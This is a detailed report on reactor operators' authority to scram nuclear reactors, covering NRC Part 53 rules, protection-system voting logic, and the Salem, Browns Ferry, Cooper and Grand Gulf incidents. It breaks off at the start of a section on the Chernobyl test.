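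The NRC evidently expects that operators will sometimes face situations their procedures and training do not cover. It requires every Part 53 plant, including a self-reliant one, to have an engineer or someone with similar scientific training available to help them in those situations. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to drop the requirement for a degree. The NRC declined, saying that someone has to understand the plant well enough to work out a novel problem.

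### Someone must still be able to shut it down

Even at a self-reliant plant, the design must let licensed operators start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. The company must make sure they are qualified to do it, and its staffing plan must provide enough generally licensed operators to monitor every fuelled reactor continually, with someone responsible for the plant at all times.

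The NRC's draft rule required this shutdown capability only at self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at interaction-dependent plants might also work off site, and that the draft did not guarantee them a way to stop the reactor. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to both classes of plant.

The NRC probably requires a shutdown switch for these operators, even though they have no role in safety, because they might still provide extra protection. In its reply about defence in depth, it said that it did not want to discourage such protection. A manual shutdown is cheap to include, and using it at the wrong moment should do no serious harm at a plant that meets the fourth criterion.

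Part 53 gives operators the means to shut down the reactor but, like the older rules, does not expressly allow them to do so without asking permission. Whether they may still depends on company procedures. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a generally licensed operator may also approve an emergency departure from the plant's licence. Reactor operators at existing plants lack this power, because the decision otherwise requires at least a senior operator.

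The chain of command is also less definite. In comments to the NRC, the company Hybrid Power Technologies said every plant should have one person on shift with authority over all operations, much like today's shift manager. It argued that poor management had contributed to the early major accidents. The NRC called such a fixed requirement "overly restrictive" and will instead review each company's proposed roles. This approach suits a reactor with a crew of two, but at a larger plant it could leave operators unsure who is in charge. That matters less if each operator can shut the reactor down alone.

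### Remote and automatic operation

Today's operators work in a control room at the plant, but Part 53 does not require that. The summary NRC's *Part 53* lists remote operation among the rule's main features, and the NRC removed draft wording that might have confined operators and engineers to the site. A self-reliant plant does not need staff on site around the clock, as long as licensed operators monitor it from somewhere.

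An operator may also hold a licence for reactors at several sites if the same company runs them all. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for licences that covered a reactor design at any site. The NRC refused because two companies with identical reactors may have different procedures, training and operating limits. The operator therefore remains as closely tied to an employer as under Part 55.

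Equipment can take over some decisions that now need a person's consent. In "load following", a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals about demand. Section 53.740 permits this if a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with especially cautious setpoints can immediately block any change that would challenge the plant's safe operation. If a company chose one of the two systems, no person would have to approve each change in power.

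Part 53 requires licensed operators to monitor any reactor that contains fuel, so it does not allow unattended operation. The NRC decides what kind of operators a plant needs mainly by whether safety depends on them. It told one commenter that the plant's degree of autonomy was not the key question. A highly automated reactor would still need individually licensed staff if a person had to step in to keep it safe once in ten years.

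The NRC has proposed going further for microreactors, very small reactors that factories could mass-produce. The NRC's summary of the proposed Part 57 describes designs and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. According to the trade publication Power Magazine, a single licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists general licensing and autonomous operation among the subjects on which the NRC requested comments, and gives June 15, 2026 as the deadline.

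An operator who oversees one reactor can study a doubtful reading for several minutes. The same operator watching thirty reactors would depend much more on equipment to identify the one that needed attention, and a shutdown switch for each reactor would be of little use if the equipment missed the problem.

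## What do automatic trips leave for the operator to do?

Every large reactor in the United States has a reactor protection system, which scrams the reactor when a measured quantity passes a setpoint. The system is faster than any operator and can't be distracted. Operators still scram reactors by hand quite often, and in February 1983 operators at a plant in New Jersey had to do it twice in three days because the automatic system had failed.

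### From sensor to rods

The system begins with sensors around the plant. Lochbaum lists seven conditions that automatically scram a boiling water reactor:

- The reactor's power is too high or is rising too quickly.
- The water level in the reactor vessel is too low.
- The pressure in the vessel is too high.
- The pressure in the containment building is too high.
- The isolation valves in the steam pipes close.
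- The valves at the turbine inlet close.
- Too much water has collected in the tank that receives water from the control rod pistons.

The condition about the tank protects the ability to scram. The pistons have to push water into it as they drive the rods in, so the system scrams the reactor while the tank still has room.

Each sensor feeds a channel, which trips if the reading passes the setpoint. Logic circuits send a scram signal if enough channels trip. In a pressurized water reactor, the signal goes to two trip breakers, large switches in the circuit that powers the rods' grippers. Opening either one drops all the rods.

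Designers try to make equipment fail safe, so a broken sensor usually trips its channel, just as a real problem would. But some faults keep a channel from tripping when it should. For example, a badly calibrated level sensor may show plenty of water until the fuel is uncovered.

### Why the channels vote

Many plants use four channels for each measurement and scram when any two of them trip. With only one channel, a single broken part could block a scram or cause a needless one.

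Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of failing to act when it should. A two-out-of-four system fails only if at least three channels fail. There are four ways to choose three channels from four, and the chance that any particular three all fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The system therefore fails about 4 times in a million.

Now suppose each channel also has a 1 percent chance of giving a false signal. A needless scram takes two false signals at once. There are six possible pairs, each with a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the system trips falsely about 6 times in 10,000. The same arithmetic gives the figures for other arrangements:

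| Arrangement | Fails to act (per million) | Trips falsely (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two out of three | 300 | 300 |
| One out of two, taken twice | 200 | 400 |
| Two out of four | 4 | 590 |

Lochbaum describes a scheme for boiling water reactors called "one out of two, taken twice." The four sensors form two pairs, and a scram needs a signal from at least one sensor in each pair. Two failures in the same pair can block the scram, so this scheme fails much more often than one that needs signals from any two of the four sensors.

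A two-out-of-four system becomes two out of three when technicians bypass one channel to repair it. Such a bypass is routine and leaves the trip working, unlike the wholesale disabling of trips at Chernobyl. If technicians put the channel in its tripped state instead, one false signal from any other channel will scram the reactor.

*Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst et al., 2012) examined 96 American scrams that better design might have prevented. The protection system itself caused 16 of them. In eight of those, a component failed in one channel while technicians had another channel tripped for testing.

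The figures in the table hold only if the channels fail independently. Suppose that one in every hundred channel failures has a cause that disables all four channels together, such as a mistake in the calibration instructions. Those shared causes alone would make the system fail about once in 10,000 times, roughly 25 times the rate in the table. A fifth channel would hardly help, because the same mistake would disable it too.

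Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A consultant to the AEC's safety advisers warned in 1969 that such a failure could prevent a scram (Lochbaum, 2018, *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*). The failed scrams at Browns Ferry in 1980 were an example. When the crew first pressed the scram buttons, 76 of the 185 control rods stayed partly out of the core. Each rod had its own piston, but half of the pistons drained into the same pipe and tank, and something had probably blocked the flow.

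### Salem, February 1983

Salem Unit 1, a pressurized water reactor, was returning to power after refuelling. At 9:55 pm on February 22, with the reactor at 20 percent power, operators were switching electrical equipment from one set of transformers to another when part of the supply failed. They lost the normal lighting, a reactor coolant pump, and the controls and readings for the only main feedwater pump in use. That pump fed the steam generators, where the reactor's heat makes steam, so the control room supervisor expected the water level in them to fall and ordered a manual scram.

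At about the same time, the level in one steam generator passed its setpoint and the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The manual signal came 3.6 seconds later and opened both, according to a letter from the NRC (1983) to Senator Joseph Biden.

The supervisor ordered the scram because of the electrical failure and its likely effect on the water level. The scram made up for the failed automatic trip, but the crew didn't realise the trip had failed. They were dealing with many other alarms and a problem with the manual scram switch, and plant staff told the NRC that the reactor had scrammed automatically.

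The plant's computer had recorded the failure. Staff examined its printout the next day to check the order of events, but they did not work out the time between them, which their procedures did not explicitly require. That afternoon an assistant general manager, convinced that staff had understood and corrected the problems, approved a restart.

At 12:21 am on February 25, with the reactor at 12 percent power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low again. The protection system sent its signal, but both breakers stayed shut. Operators scrammed the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. They were still unsure whether the trip alarm had been genuine, and they sent for technicians, who found the fault in about two hours. No one discovered from the first printout that the same thing had happened on February 22 until February 26, after questions from the NRC.

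The fault was in the undervoltage trip device. A coil held back a latch in each breaker, and an automatic signal cut the coil's current to let the latch open the breaker. At Salem, friction jammed the latch. The manual signal also cut that current, but as the NRC explained in a bulletin to other plants, it separately energised a "shunt trip" coil that could open the breaker by another mechanism. The shunt coil stopped the reactor both times.

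Westinghouse, which made the breakers, had recommended regular maintenance and a particular lubricant in a 1974 bulletin, after a breaker malfunctioned at another plant. Salem's managers said they had never heard of the bulletin. Their staff did no preventive maintenance on the breakers from their installation in 1976 until January 1983. The Westinghouse representative who helped with the work that month did not know about the recommended lubricant either. Salem also had two warnings from the neighbouring Unit 2, where a single breaker failed to open in August 1982 and again in January 1983.

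Before Salem, the best-known estimate was that a scram would fail about once in 28,000 attempts. At that rate, the chance of two independent failures would be less than one in 700 million. The two failures at Salem were not independent, because nobody had repaired the breakers. Once the first trip had failed, the second was quite likely to fail too.

### If Salem had been at full power

The operators had more time because the reactor was at low power. The NRC described a much worse case, in which a similar reactor at full power lost all its feedwater and the automatic scram failed. A manual scram within 30 seconds would prevent appreciable overheating. If the operators scrammed the reactor after about 75 seconds, the pressure would still stay near normal. If they did so after about 90 seconds, it could exceed 3,200 pounds per square inch, enough to raise the risk that valves needed for emergency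 cooling would bend.

Salem's crew would therefore have been in time on both nights, with about a minute to spare on the second. If the control room switches had also failed, someone could have gone to the switchgear room two floors below to cut power to the rods. Getting there takes about a minute, which would have used up most of the remaining time.

Operators could also limit the pressure by stopping the turbine. If they did so 30 seconds into the event, the NRC expected the pressure to peak at about 2,700 pounds per square inch even without a scram, because the steam generators would keep their water for longer. There should then be little or no damage to the fuel.

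### The rules that followed

The NRC found that the operators had responded satisfactorily, and it blamed the company's management. It proposed an $850,000 fine and allowed the plant to restart. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, did not share his colleagues' confidence that the underlying causes had been found and fixed.

In July 1983, the agency wrote to every reactor owner about the wider lessons. The letter, NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), is usually called Generic Letter 83-28. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", an expected kind of disturbance in which the automatic scram fails. The NRC wanted owners to:

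- understand why a reactor had scrammed, and how its safety equipment had responded, before restarting it;
- keep accurate lists of safety equipment and complete information from its manufacturers;
- test safety equipment after maintenance;
- maintain and test the trip breakers, and make automatic signals operate the shunt coil too.

The change to the shunt coil would probably have prevented both failures at Salem, and a proper review would have prevented the second. An owner could decline an item by giving a safety reason, despite the letter's title. Three years later, Georgia Power wrote an eleven-sheet scram report at Vogtle that is the kind of review the NRC had in mind.

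The NRC had been arguing with the industry about failed scrams since before Salem, and in June 1984 it adopted section 50.62 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. Every pressurized water reactor must have separate equipment that stops the turbine and starts the backup feedwater supply if a scram fails. Boiling water reactors need a second means of triggering rod insertion, an automatic trip for the pumps that recirculate water through the core, and a system that can inject a boron solution.

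Pressurized water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, independent automatic scram system. Westinghouse reactors, including Salem, are not required to have one, probably because the NRC expected most failed scrams in them to be fairly mild, especially if the turbine stopped early.

A second scram system might not have solved the problem at Salem. At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked the agency's task force how such a system would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. Staff who neglect one set of breakers may neglect the other. But if the second system uses different equipment, the same neglect is less likely to disable both at once.

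Lochbaum considers the 1984 rule "too little, too late" because he thinks the NRC's bulletins after Browns Ferry and Salem had already made owners fix the known faults. The NRC later reviewed the rule and judged it effective at a reasonable cost, though it remained uncertain how reliable protection systems were. Lochbaum is probably right about the faults the bulletins covered, but the rule's separate equipment is more useful against a fault that nobody has found yet.

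### A manual scram with its own path

The manual scram worked at Salem because it did not depend entirely on the equipment that had failed. American design guidance had called for this kind of separation since 1973, when the AEC issued Regulatory Guide 1.62, now maintained by the NRC. The guide recommended that switches be within easy reach in the control room and that manual and automatic scrams share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the devices at the end of the chain, such as the breakers and the rods.

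Salem's fault was in the breakers, which the automatic and manual trips shared. The guidance would have allowed that sharing, and the manual trip worked because it used a second coil inside each breaker. At Browns Ferry the blockage was further along, where water had to drain for either kind of scram to work, so pressing the manual scram buttons could not get around it.

*Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008) is the NRC's draft of a revised guide, which it issued in 2010. The draft relies on IEEE 603, a safety-system standard that NRC regulations apply to newer plants. Under the standard, no single failure may disable the manual controls. Under the draft, manual controls in digital protection systems should connect after the computers' outputs. That way, a software fault could block the automatic signal without blocking the operator's.

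Once a person or a machine has started a scram or other protective action, it should run to completion. An operator who has second thoughts should not be able to stop the rods halfway. The NRC's draft does allow an operator to intervene when a procedure calls for it, for example after verifying that a safety system started by mistake.

### How much time a person needs

Designers can leave some protective actions entirely to operators, but only if the operators have enough time to act. In a 2008 draft, the NRC said they should normally have 30 minutes unless the designer can justify less. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says in *Early initiation of safety systems* that its inspectors expect a plant to stay within safe limits for roughly the first half hour without relying on an operator to start, adjust or stop a safety system.

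This standard limits what a designer may count on, but operators don't have to wait, and Salem's crew acted within seconds. In the worst case the NRC described there, operators would have had only about 90 seconds to scram manually, far too little for a designer to count on. The 1984 rule requires an automatic turbine trip, so designers need not rely on an operator in those first minutes.

In 1982, NRC staff working on *Item B-17*, a study of which actions to automate, made the rough assumption that automatic safety controls failed about once in 10,000 demands. They assumed that trained operators failed about once in 100 under the stress of an emergency's early stages, and once in 1,000 later on. The staff called the uncertainties in the analysis very large.

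On those figures, equipment is a hundred times more reliable than a person in the first minutes, so it should normally act first. A person who succeeds 99 times in 100 is still an excellent backup, as long as the fault that kept the equipment from acting has not also misled the person. The NRC closed the study in 2000 without requiring more automation, partly because training and emergency procedures had improved.

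### Backing up a failed trip

The operator's most urgent job is to scram the reactor when the automatic system should have done so and hasn't. If the first manual attempt failed too, Salem's emergency procedure required operators, in order, to press the control room buttons for the breakers, stop the turbine, start emergency injection of borated water, and open the breakers or cut the power by hand in the switchgear room.

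After the two failures, Salem's owner proposed that operators start by tripping the reactor manually whenever an automatic trip signal arrived, without first working out whether the automatic trip had succeeded. This has almost no downside, because the reactor should already be scramming. It also removes the uncertainty Salem's crew felt about whether the alarm was genuine.

### Scramming before the setpoint

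Operators can also scram a reactor when a reading is approaching a setpoint. On June 17, 2025, operators at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi scrammed the reactor by hand after they saw the vacuum falling in the condenser, which turns used steam from the turbine back into water. The crew began restarting the reactor on June 19 and reached full power the next day, according to an NRC inspection report by Dodson (2025), *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station*.

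An earlier scram at the same plant shows why a crew might not wait for an automatic trip. On November 10, 2024, a failed power supply let air leak into the condenser. Following their procedure, the operators cut power to 84 percent, then scrammed the reactor at 3:37 am when the condenser vacuum kept falling. The plant then lost its main feedwater pumps, and at 5:45 am the main steam isolation valves closed, cutting the reactor off from the condenser.

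A boiling water reactor scrams automatically if those valves close. But this reactor had already been shut down for two hours, so the crew had only decay heat to remove. They used a backup water system and a relief valve until they restored the condenser at about 10 am.

In February 2025, Grand Gulf's operators again scrammed the reactor by hand because of poor condenser vacuum, after rainwater leaked into a building and cut power to some safety equipment. It was the plant's third manual scram in just over seven months.

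Older national figures come from Quinn and colleagues, who counted 383 scrams at American power reactors between January 2007 and July 2012, or about 70 a year. They closely examined 96 that better equipment or procedures might have prevented. Operators had started 40 of those 96, about 42 percent, but the share among all scrams could be higher or lower. Even so, manual scrams are a normal part of running a reactor.

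### Conditions without a sensor

The protection system can respond only to quantities its designers chose to measure. Fire, for example, is not among the seven conditions on Lochbaum's list. A fire in electrical cables could destroy equipment the crew would need after a scram while the reactor's power, pressure and water level stayed normal for some time.

Plants practise for such fires. Four days before the June scram at Grand Gulf, NRC inspectors watched the fire brigade respond to an unannounced drill for a cable fire in the auxiliary building. In a real fire, the control room crew may have little more to go on than an alarm and a colleague's description over the phone. They would have to judge which cables the fire could reach, and whether to scram while the pumps and valves for removing decay heat still worked.

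## When have control-room crews failed to scram in time?

A crew in Alabama had to make that kind of judgement during a cable fire on March 22, 1975, and scrammed the reactor about 11 minutes after its instruments began to malfunction. At Grand Gulf in 2016, operators watched the reactor's power swing for 44 minutes until the automatic system scrammed it. At Cooper, a plant in Nebraska, a crew found in 2003 that it had missed a required scram, discussed whether to scram late, and decided not to. All three crews had working scram switches and people with the authority to use them. None of the delays damaged a reactor core.

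### Browns Ferry, March 22, 1975

Units 1 and 2 at Browns Ferry were at full power. Below the control room, workers were sealing gaps where electrical cables passed through a wall, and they used a candle to find air leaks. At about 12:20 pm the flame set the foam sealant on fire. The workers tried to put the fire out themselves, and about 15 minutes passed before anyone raised the alarm.

From about 12:40, the Unit 1 operators saw emergency cooling pumps start although the reactor did not need them. They stopped pumps, which then restarted. Lights on the control panel brightened, dimmed and went out. At 12:51, after the reactor's power had begun to fall for no obvious reason, the operators scrammed Unit 1. They scrammed Unit 2 about ten minutes later.

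The fire went on to disable Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems, and the crew had to keep the core covered with pumps meant for other jobs. By then they had only decay heat to remove. They would have been in much more trouble if the reactor had still been at full power.

Whether this crew failed is debatable. No reading had passed a scram setpoint, so the operators had to decide for themselves whether the reactor was in jeopardy. They noticed the strange behaviour and knew about the fire, but seem to have taken several minutes to recognise that together these were a reason to shut down. In hindsight, pumps that start by themselves during a cable fire are enough reason to scram. Investigators were more concerned with the candle, the flammable foam, and the designers' decision to run cables for backup systems so close together.

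### Cooper, July 7, 2003

The crew at Cooper had a much clearer instruction. The boiling water reactor was at full power when workers mistakenly caused a valve to close while returning it to service after maintenance. The valve normally drained one of the heaters that warm water on its way to the reactor. With the valve closed, water filled the heater and backed up into two moisture separators, A and C, which dry the steam between the high-pressure and low-pressure parts of the turbine.

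Water entering the low-pressure turbine can damage it, and at other plants damaged turbines have caused fires. Two of Cooper's procedures therefore required a manual scram if both separators had high-level alarms at the same time. The times below come from the NRC's *Cooper Nuclear Station* (2005), an inspection report based on the control room log and an alarm printout.

| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
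| 3:59:17 | The heater's high-level alarm sounds |
| 4:00:41 | Reactor power peaks at 103.8 percent because the incoming water is colder |
| 4:01:24 | Separator C alarms, and the crew should now cut power rapidly |
| 4:01:37 | Separator A alarms too, and the crew should now scram |
| 4:03:18 | A's alarm clears, then returns nine seconds later |
| 4:03:41 | C's alarm clears |
| 4:04:00 | A's alarm clears again |
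| 4:04:18 | Operators begin to cut power |
| 4:05:00 | The shift manager logs a decision not to scram |
| 4:05:18 | Operators finish reducing the flow of water through the core, which lowers power |
| 4:06:37 | C's alarm returns for 23 seconds |
| 4:30:38 | The heater's alarm clears |

The two separator alarms were on together for 101 seconds, and then for another 14 seconds after separator A's alarm returned. Nobody scrammed the reactor. Even the power reduction came almost three minutes late, after both alarms had cleared.

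After cutting power, the operators reread the alarm procedure to check their work and realised that they should have scrammed. The instruction was in bold type, with "Scram Actions" in the margin, but it was on the second page of the relevant section.

Cooper's conduct of operations procedure had a rule for this situation. If a condition called for an action and then cleared before the crew could take it, "the action shall still be executed". The crew knew the rule and discussed it. One member recommended a scram and another advised against it. The shift manager phoned his supervisor for clarification, and the crew left the reactor running.

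### The shift manager's reasons

The shift manager wrote in the log that the plant was in a "safe, stable condition". Ordering a scram would not be "a prudent, conservative decision", in his view, because it would put the plant through another disturbance. (The entry is timed at 4:05, before the power cut was complete, but the operators said they noticed the missed scram only afterwards. He may have written it a little later.)

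This was a serious argument. A scram has risks of its own, and this one was meant to protect the turbine, which the NRC did not count as a safety function when it rated the crew's mistake. By the time the crew noticed the instruction, both alarms were off and power was lower. Scramming then would have meant accepting those risks for a problem that seemed to have gone away. Later events partly supported him, because C's alarm came back but A's did not, so the condition that required a scram never recurred.

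The inspectors agreed that this argument would have been reasonable if the plant had been stable, but they concluded that the plant was not stable. The heater still had a high-level alarm, C's alarm came back, and the reactor had not settled after the power cut. They added that the argument works only if the crew fully understands why the procedure calls for a scram and has checked that none of those reasons still applies.

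The second objection seems stronger. The crew had overlooked the instruction a few minutes earlier, so it was poorly placed to judge the reasons for it. A's alarm had already cleared once and returned within seconds, so a brief period without the alarm was weak evidence that the water was under control. The crew also could not tell from a cleared alarm whether water had already damaged the turbine.

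### What the NRC and the company concluded

The NRC found two violations. The crew did not scram while both alarms were on, and it still did not scram once it realised its mistake. Both failures broke the plant's technical specifications, which required the company to follow the kinds of written procedure listed in Regulatory Guide 1.33. That indirect legal route was therefore enough for an inspector to find a violation.

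The NRC gave both violations its lowest rating, "very low safety significance", and did not issue a formal citation for either. All the equipment the plant would have needed in an accident was available. But the inspectors considered the violations more than minor, because a crew that ignored a different scram instruction could put the reactor itself at risk.

The NRC's Office of Investigations also looked into whether operators and managers had broken the rules on purpose. After reviewing the interviews, the agency "did not come to a conclusion" that they had. This is a fairly generous view of the second violation, since the crew had discussed the rule before setting it aside. But a shift manager who phones a supervisor to clarify a rule may honestly be unsure what it requires.

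The plant's owner, Nebraska Public Power District, was more sympathetic to the crew. Its first evaluation focused on the mistakes with the valve. In a second, opened in April 2004, the company concluded that the operators had been working methodically through their procedure and that the alarms had cleared by the time they reached the scram instruction. It thought they were then right to stop and check whether the instruction still made sense.

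The inspectors rejected this defence. Cooper's general alarm procedure allowed operators to take steps out of order when something was more urgent, and the scram instruction was clearly marked. If operators could leave a scram until they had finished the steps printed above it, they might scram too late.

The company reformatted its alarm procedures and gave crews more training, which the inspectors thought would be enough to prevent a repeat. It also rewrote the rule the crew had set aside, so that a shift manager could forgo certain immediate manual actions if the condition that required them cleared at once.

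That change turned part of a duty into a matter of judgement. It is defensible, because crews will lose respect for a rule that forces them to scram over a two-second false alarm. But it also gives more discretion to the person whose judgement the inspectors had just faulted, and it leaves the meaning of "immediately" open to argument. The Cooper alarms had been on together for nearly two minutes, so the new rule probably should not have excused that crew, though a shift manager under pressure might well read it differently.

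The inspectors reported the new rule without objecting to it. In a covering letter, however, the NRC said that it and the company had reached different conclusions about the event. The NRC asked how the company trained operators to scram manually, how strictly it expected them to follow scram instructions, and whether the crew's actions in 2003 would meet the company's current standards.

### Grand Gulf, June 17, 2016

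A crew at Grand Gulf let a problem continue for 44 minutes, exactly nine years before operators there promptly scrammed the reactor over a falling condenser vacuum. Entergy, the plant's owner, investigated the earlier event, and the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Task Force FAQ Log* (2017) reproduces its evaluation.

The crew had lowered the reactor to about 65 percent power to test the stop valves, which can quickly shut off steam to the turbine. At 2:12 am, while one stop valve was closed for the test, a second closed unexpectedly. The valves that regulate the steam began opening and closing to keep the pressure steady.

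In a boiling water reactor, higher pressure collapses steam bubbles in the core, which leaves more water to slow the neutrons down. Slower neutrons are more likely to split uranium, so power rises. When the pressure drops, more bubbles form and power falls. In the first four minutes, Grand Gulf's power swung between 58 and 86 percent.

According to Entergy's timeline, the operator at the controls when the swings began asked whether the core had become unstable, and recommended cutting power or scramming. The control room supervisor replied that the steam valves were causing the swings. The diagnosis was correct, but the crew treated it as a reason to keep the reactor running while they tried to reopen the first valve. The shift manager agreed, as did an extra manager there to oversee the night's work.

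The attempts to fix the valve did not help, and some made the swings worse. NRC inspectors concluded that operators at the turbine had unknowingly diverted hydraulic fluid from the valves by holding down the test buttons. The swings shrank when the operators released the buttons and grew again during later attempts. At about 2:30, someone from the electricity grid phoned to ask whether the shift manager knew that the plant's output was cycling the grid. He knew, and said the crew was working on it.

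The crew began inserting four control rods at 2:51 to bring the power down. They planned to scram the reactor by hand if that failed to steady it, but they had set no time limit. The automatic system scrammed the reactor at 2:56.

The power cut had in fact triggered the automatic scram. The plant's monitors for unstable swings in the core responded only to swings within a certain range of frequencies, and for most of the 44 minutes the swings were outside that range. Inserting the rods made them smaller but faster, which brought them within it. A crew that assumed the equipment would scram the reactor if the swings became dangerous would have been relying on monitors that were not counting the larger ones.

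### The rule the crew did not recognise

After power became unstable at the LaSalle plant in Illinois in 1988, the NRC made Grand Gulf and other boiling water reactors adopt a rule requiring a prompt shutdown if power swung by 10 percent or more. When power later swung past that limit at Grand Gulf, the crew should have scrammed the reactor almost at once. An NRC special inspection team reported that the operators did not realise the swings had passed the limit (Lochbaum, 2017, *Grand Gulf*).

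Lochbaum gives slightly different figures, with 40 minutes of troubleshooting and power swinging between 63 and 76 percent. The swings exceed 10 percent in both accounts.

In its evaluation, Entergy treated the event more as a failure of judgement. The crew had considered the procedure for core instability and ruled it out, because a chart of power against water flow showed the reactor outside the region where instability was likely. The plant had no specific procedure for a fault in the pressure control system. Entergy's managers concluded that the crew should still have scrammed within the first few minutes, because they could not control how the reactor was behaving.

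The operators believed they were being careful. They assigned people to watch the reactor's power, pressure and water level but set no limits at which those people should act. The only limit they set was for temperature differences in the turbine. The supervisor had a rough limit in mind for the reactor but never told the operators. A reactor engineer repeatedly calculated whether the fuel was within its temperature-related limits, but the calculation was reliable only when power was steady.

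The people who might have taken a wider view were busy or badly informed. The shift technical advisor, whose job was to give an independent opinion, was also supervising the valve test and spent the whole event out by the turbine, and nobody called him or her back. The extra manager began looking for the cause of the valve fault and stopped overseeing the crew. The shift manager phoned two managers outside the control room, but he did not mention the power swings and they did not ask.

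The operators later said they had lost track of how much time had passed. Earlier experience had probably misled them too. Grand Gulf's turbine controls had been faulty for years, and crews had got used to keeping the plant running through these problems without a scram. This crew thought a fault from 2015 had recurred, but the cause was different.

Entergy's assessors had recently watched the crew in the simulator and rated it above "satisfactory" in every category. But the company had not trained its crews on simulated faults for which no procedure existed.

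In a draft response to Entergy, the NRC's staff wrote that the operators should have scrammed or shut down at 2:27 and again at 2:49, but went back to the valve both times. The three violations Lochbaum lists from the special inspection all relate to mistakes that September with valves and a backup cooling system, not to the power swings.

The next day, Entergy took the shift manager and the supervisor off duty until they had completed interviews and simulator tests. By August it had also issued a procedure for faults in the pressure controls.

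### Would more authority have helped?

Legal authority to scram most helps an operator who is ready to act but would otherwise need permission. None of these three crews delayed because it lacked permission. At Cooper, the shift manager was already in charge of the plant, and he phoned for an interpretation of the rule. At Grand Gulf, Entergy expected reactor operators to scram the reactor themselves if they could not keep it under control. The operator who recommended a scram in the first four minutes could have pressed the buttons.

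In both crews, one person could have acted on a view that was instead treated as advice for a supervisor. Entergy's evaluation is inconsistent about whether the operator at the controls recommended a scram. Its timeline includes the recommendation, but elsewhere it criticises the reactor operators for not advocating a scram. It also notes that an operator had initially thought the plant should be scrammed. The operator probably raised the idea once, heard a confident and correct explanation of the swings, and let it drop.

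The causes of the delays were different, and so are the likely remedies:

- **Not seeing what the signs meant.** The Browns Ferry crew needed to connect the fire with the odd behaviour of its equipment. Better information about which cables were burning would have helped, as would someone with no other task than to think about the reactor. More authority would not have told the operators anything new.
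- **Not recognising that a rule applied.** The Grand Gulf crew knew that the power was swinging but not that the swings required a scram. The Cooper crew made a similar mistake in the first few minutes, when it had both alarms and had not reached the instruction. Training and clearer procedures can fix much of this, and an automatic trip at the same limit would fix more.
- **Knowing the rule and arguing against it.** This was the Cooper crew's second mistake. A legal duty is more useful than authority here, because it gives the person who wants to scram something firmer than an opinion. But Cooper's crew already had a written duty with no exception for cleared alarms, and it still talked itself out of the scram.

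The crews in the two disagreements could still have changed the outcome by using their authority differently. When any licensed operator may scram alone, one who firmly believes the reactor should be shut down doesn't need the others to agree. A company could tell its crews to scram whenever someone seriously recommends it, and to discuss it afterwards. That would cause more unnecessary scrams, but it would probably have shut down Grand Gulf about 40 minutes earlier.

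### The cases that come to light

These cases are weak evidence of how often crews hesitate. Operators scram reactors by hand many times a year, and a prompt scram usually gets a few lines in an inspection report. Salem's crew got more attention in 1983 because the plant's breakers had failed. Inspectors write at length about the failures they find, so a collection of detailed cases will make operators look worse than they usually are.

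Other failures probably never reach the public record. Inspectors at Cooper could reconstruct the delay to the second because the alarm system had printed the times, and the shift manager had written down his reasons. Even so, the company took more than nine months to start a separate evaluation of the missed scram, and the NRC published its findings two years after the event. While reviewing its rule, the company reopened a file from 2000 to look at other plants where operators had failed to scram by hand.

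Grand Gulf's delay ended in an automatic scram, which a company has to report and explain. The NRC (2016) didn't announce its special inspection until the end of October. The announcement specifically described only the September mistakes and otherwise referred to "several recent operational events". If the four control rods had steadied the reactor at 2:55 am, the crew would have had to explain large power swings, but not a scram.

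## When has protection been switched off, or the decision taken out of the control room?

The crews at Browns Ferry, Cooper and Grand Gulf had working scram switches and could decide for themselves whether to use them. An operator can lose a working scram, or control of the decision, and still formally have the authority to scram. At Chernobyl in 1986, the scram itself helped to destroy the reactor. At Watts Bar in Tennessee and Davis-Besse in Ohio, people outside the control room made or steered the decision to continue.

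### The test at Chernobyl

Chernobyl's Unit 4, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor type with a core of graphite blocks. About 1,660 separate tubes ran through the graphite, holding the fuel and the water that boiled around it. On April 25, 1986, the staff began lowering the power for maintenance and to test whether a turbine without steam would keep spinning long enough to power the cooling pumps in a blackout. The plant should have settled this before the unit opened in 1983.

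The fullest official account is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the advisory group that wrote it. Its annexes include the report of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl.

At 2 pm, with the reactor at half power, the grid controller in Kyiv asked the plant to postpone the test. The staff did not start lowering the power again until 11:10 pm. At 12:28 am, while they were switching between automatic power controls, the reactor's heat output fell from about 500 megawatts to 30 or less, for reasons nobody has fully explained. They raised it to 200 megawatts by about 1 am. Xenon had built up in the core by then, and they had to withdraw nearly all the control rods to overcome it.

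The test plan specified 700 megawatts. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test, later wrote in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that he chose to go ahead at 200. He had drawn up the test programme, and said he had picked 700 only because he expected to check some safety valves first. The IAEA's advisers, however, thought the staff had been unable to reach 700.

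Dyatlov had good reason to defend his choices, because a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison, but he did say that this decision was his. On either account, the staff changed the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had analysed. The advisers criticised this more harshly than anything else the staff did.

### What the crew switched off

The crew left the most important trips alone, and the rules permitted much of what they did, contrary to the popular story that they disabled every safety system the reactor had. Some of the systems were easy to disable. Operators could bypass an automatic scram by connecting a jumper wire between two accessible terminals, which blocked the whole trip rather than just one of its channels. The plant's procedures sometimes allowed this.

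| Protection | What the crew did | Did it break the rules? |
|---|---|---|
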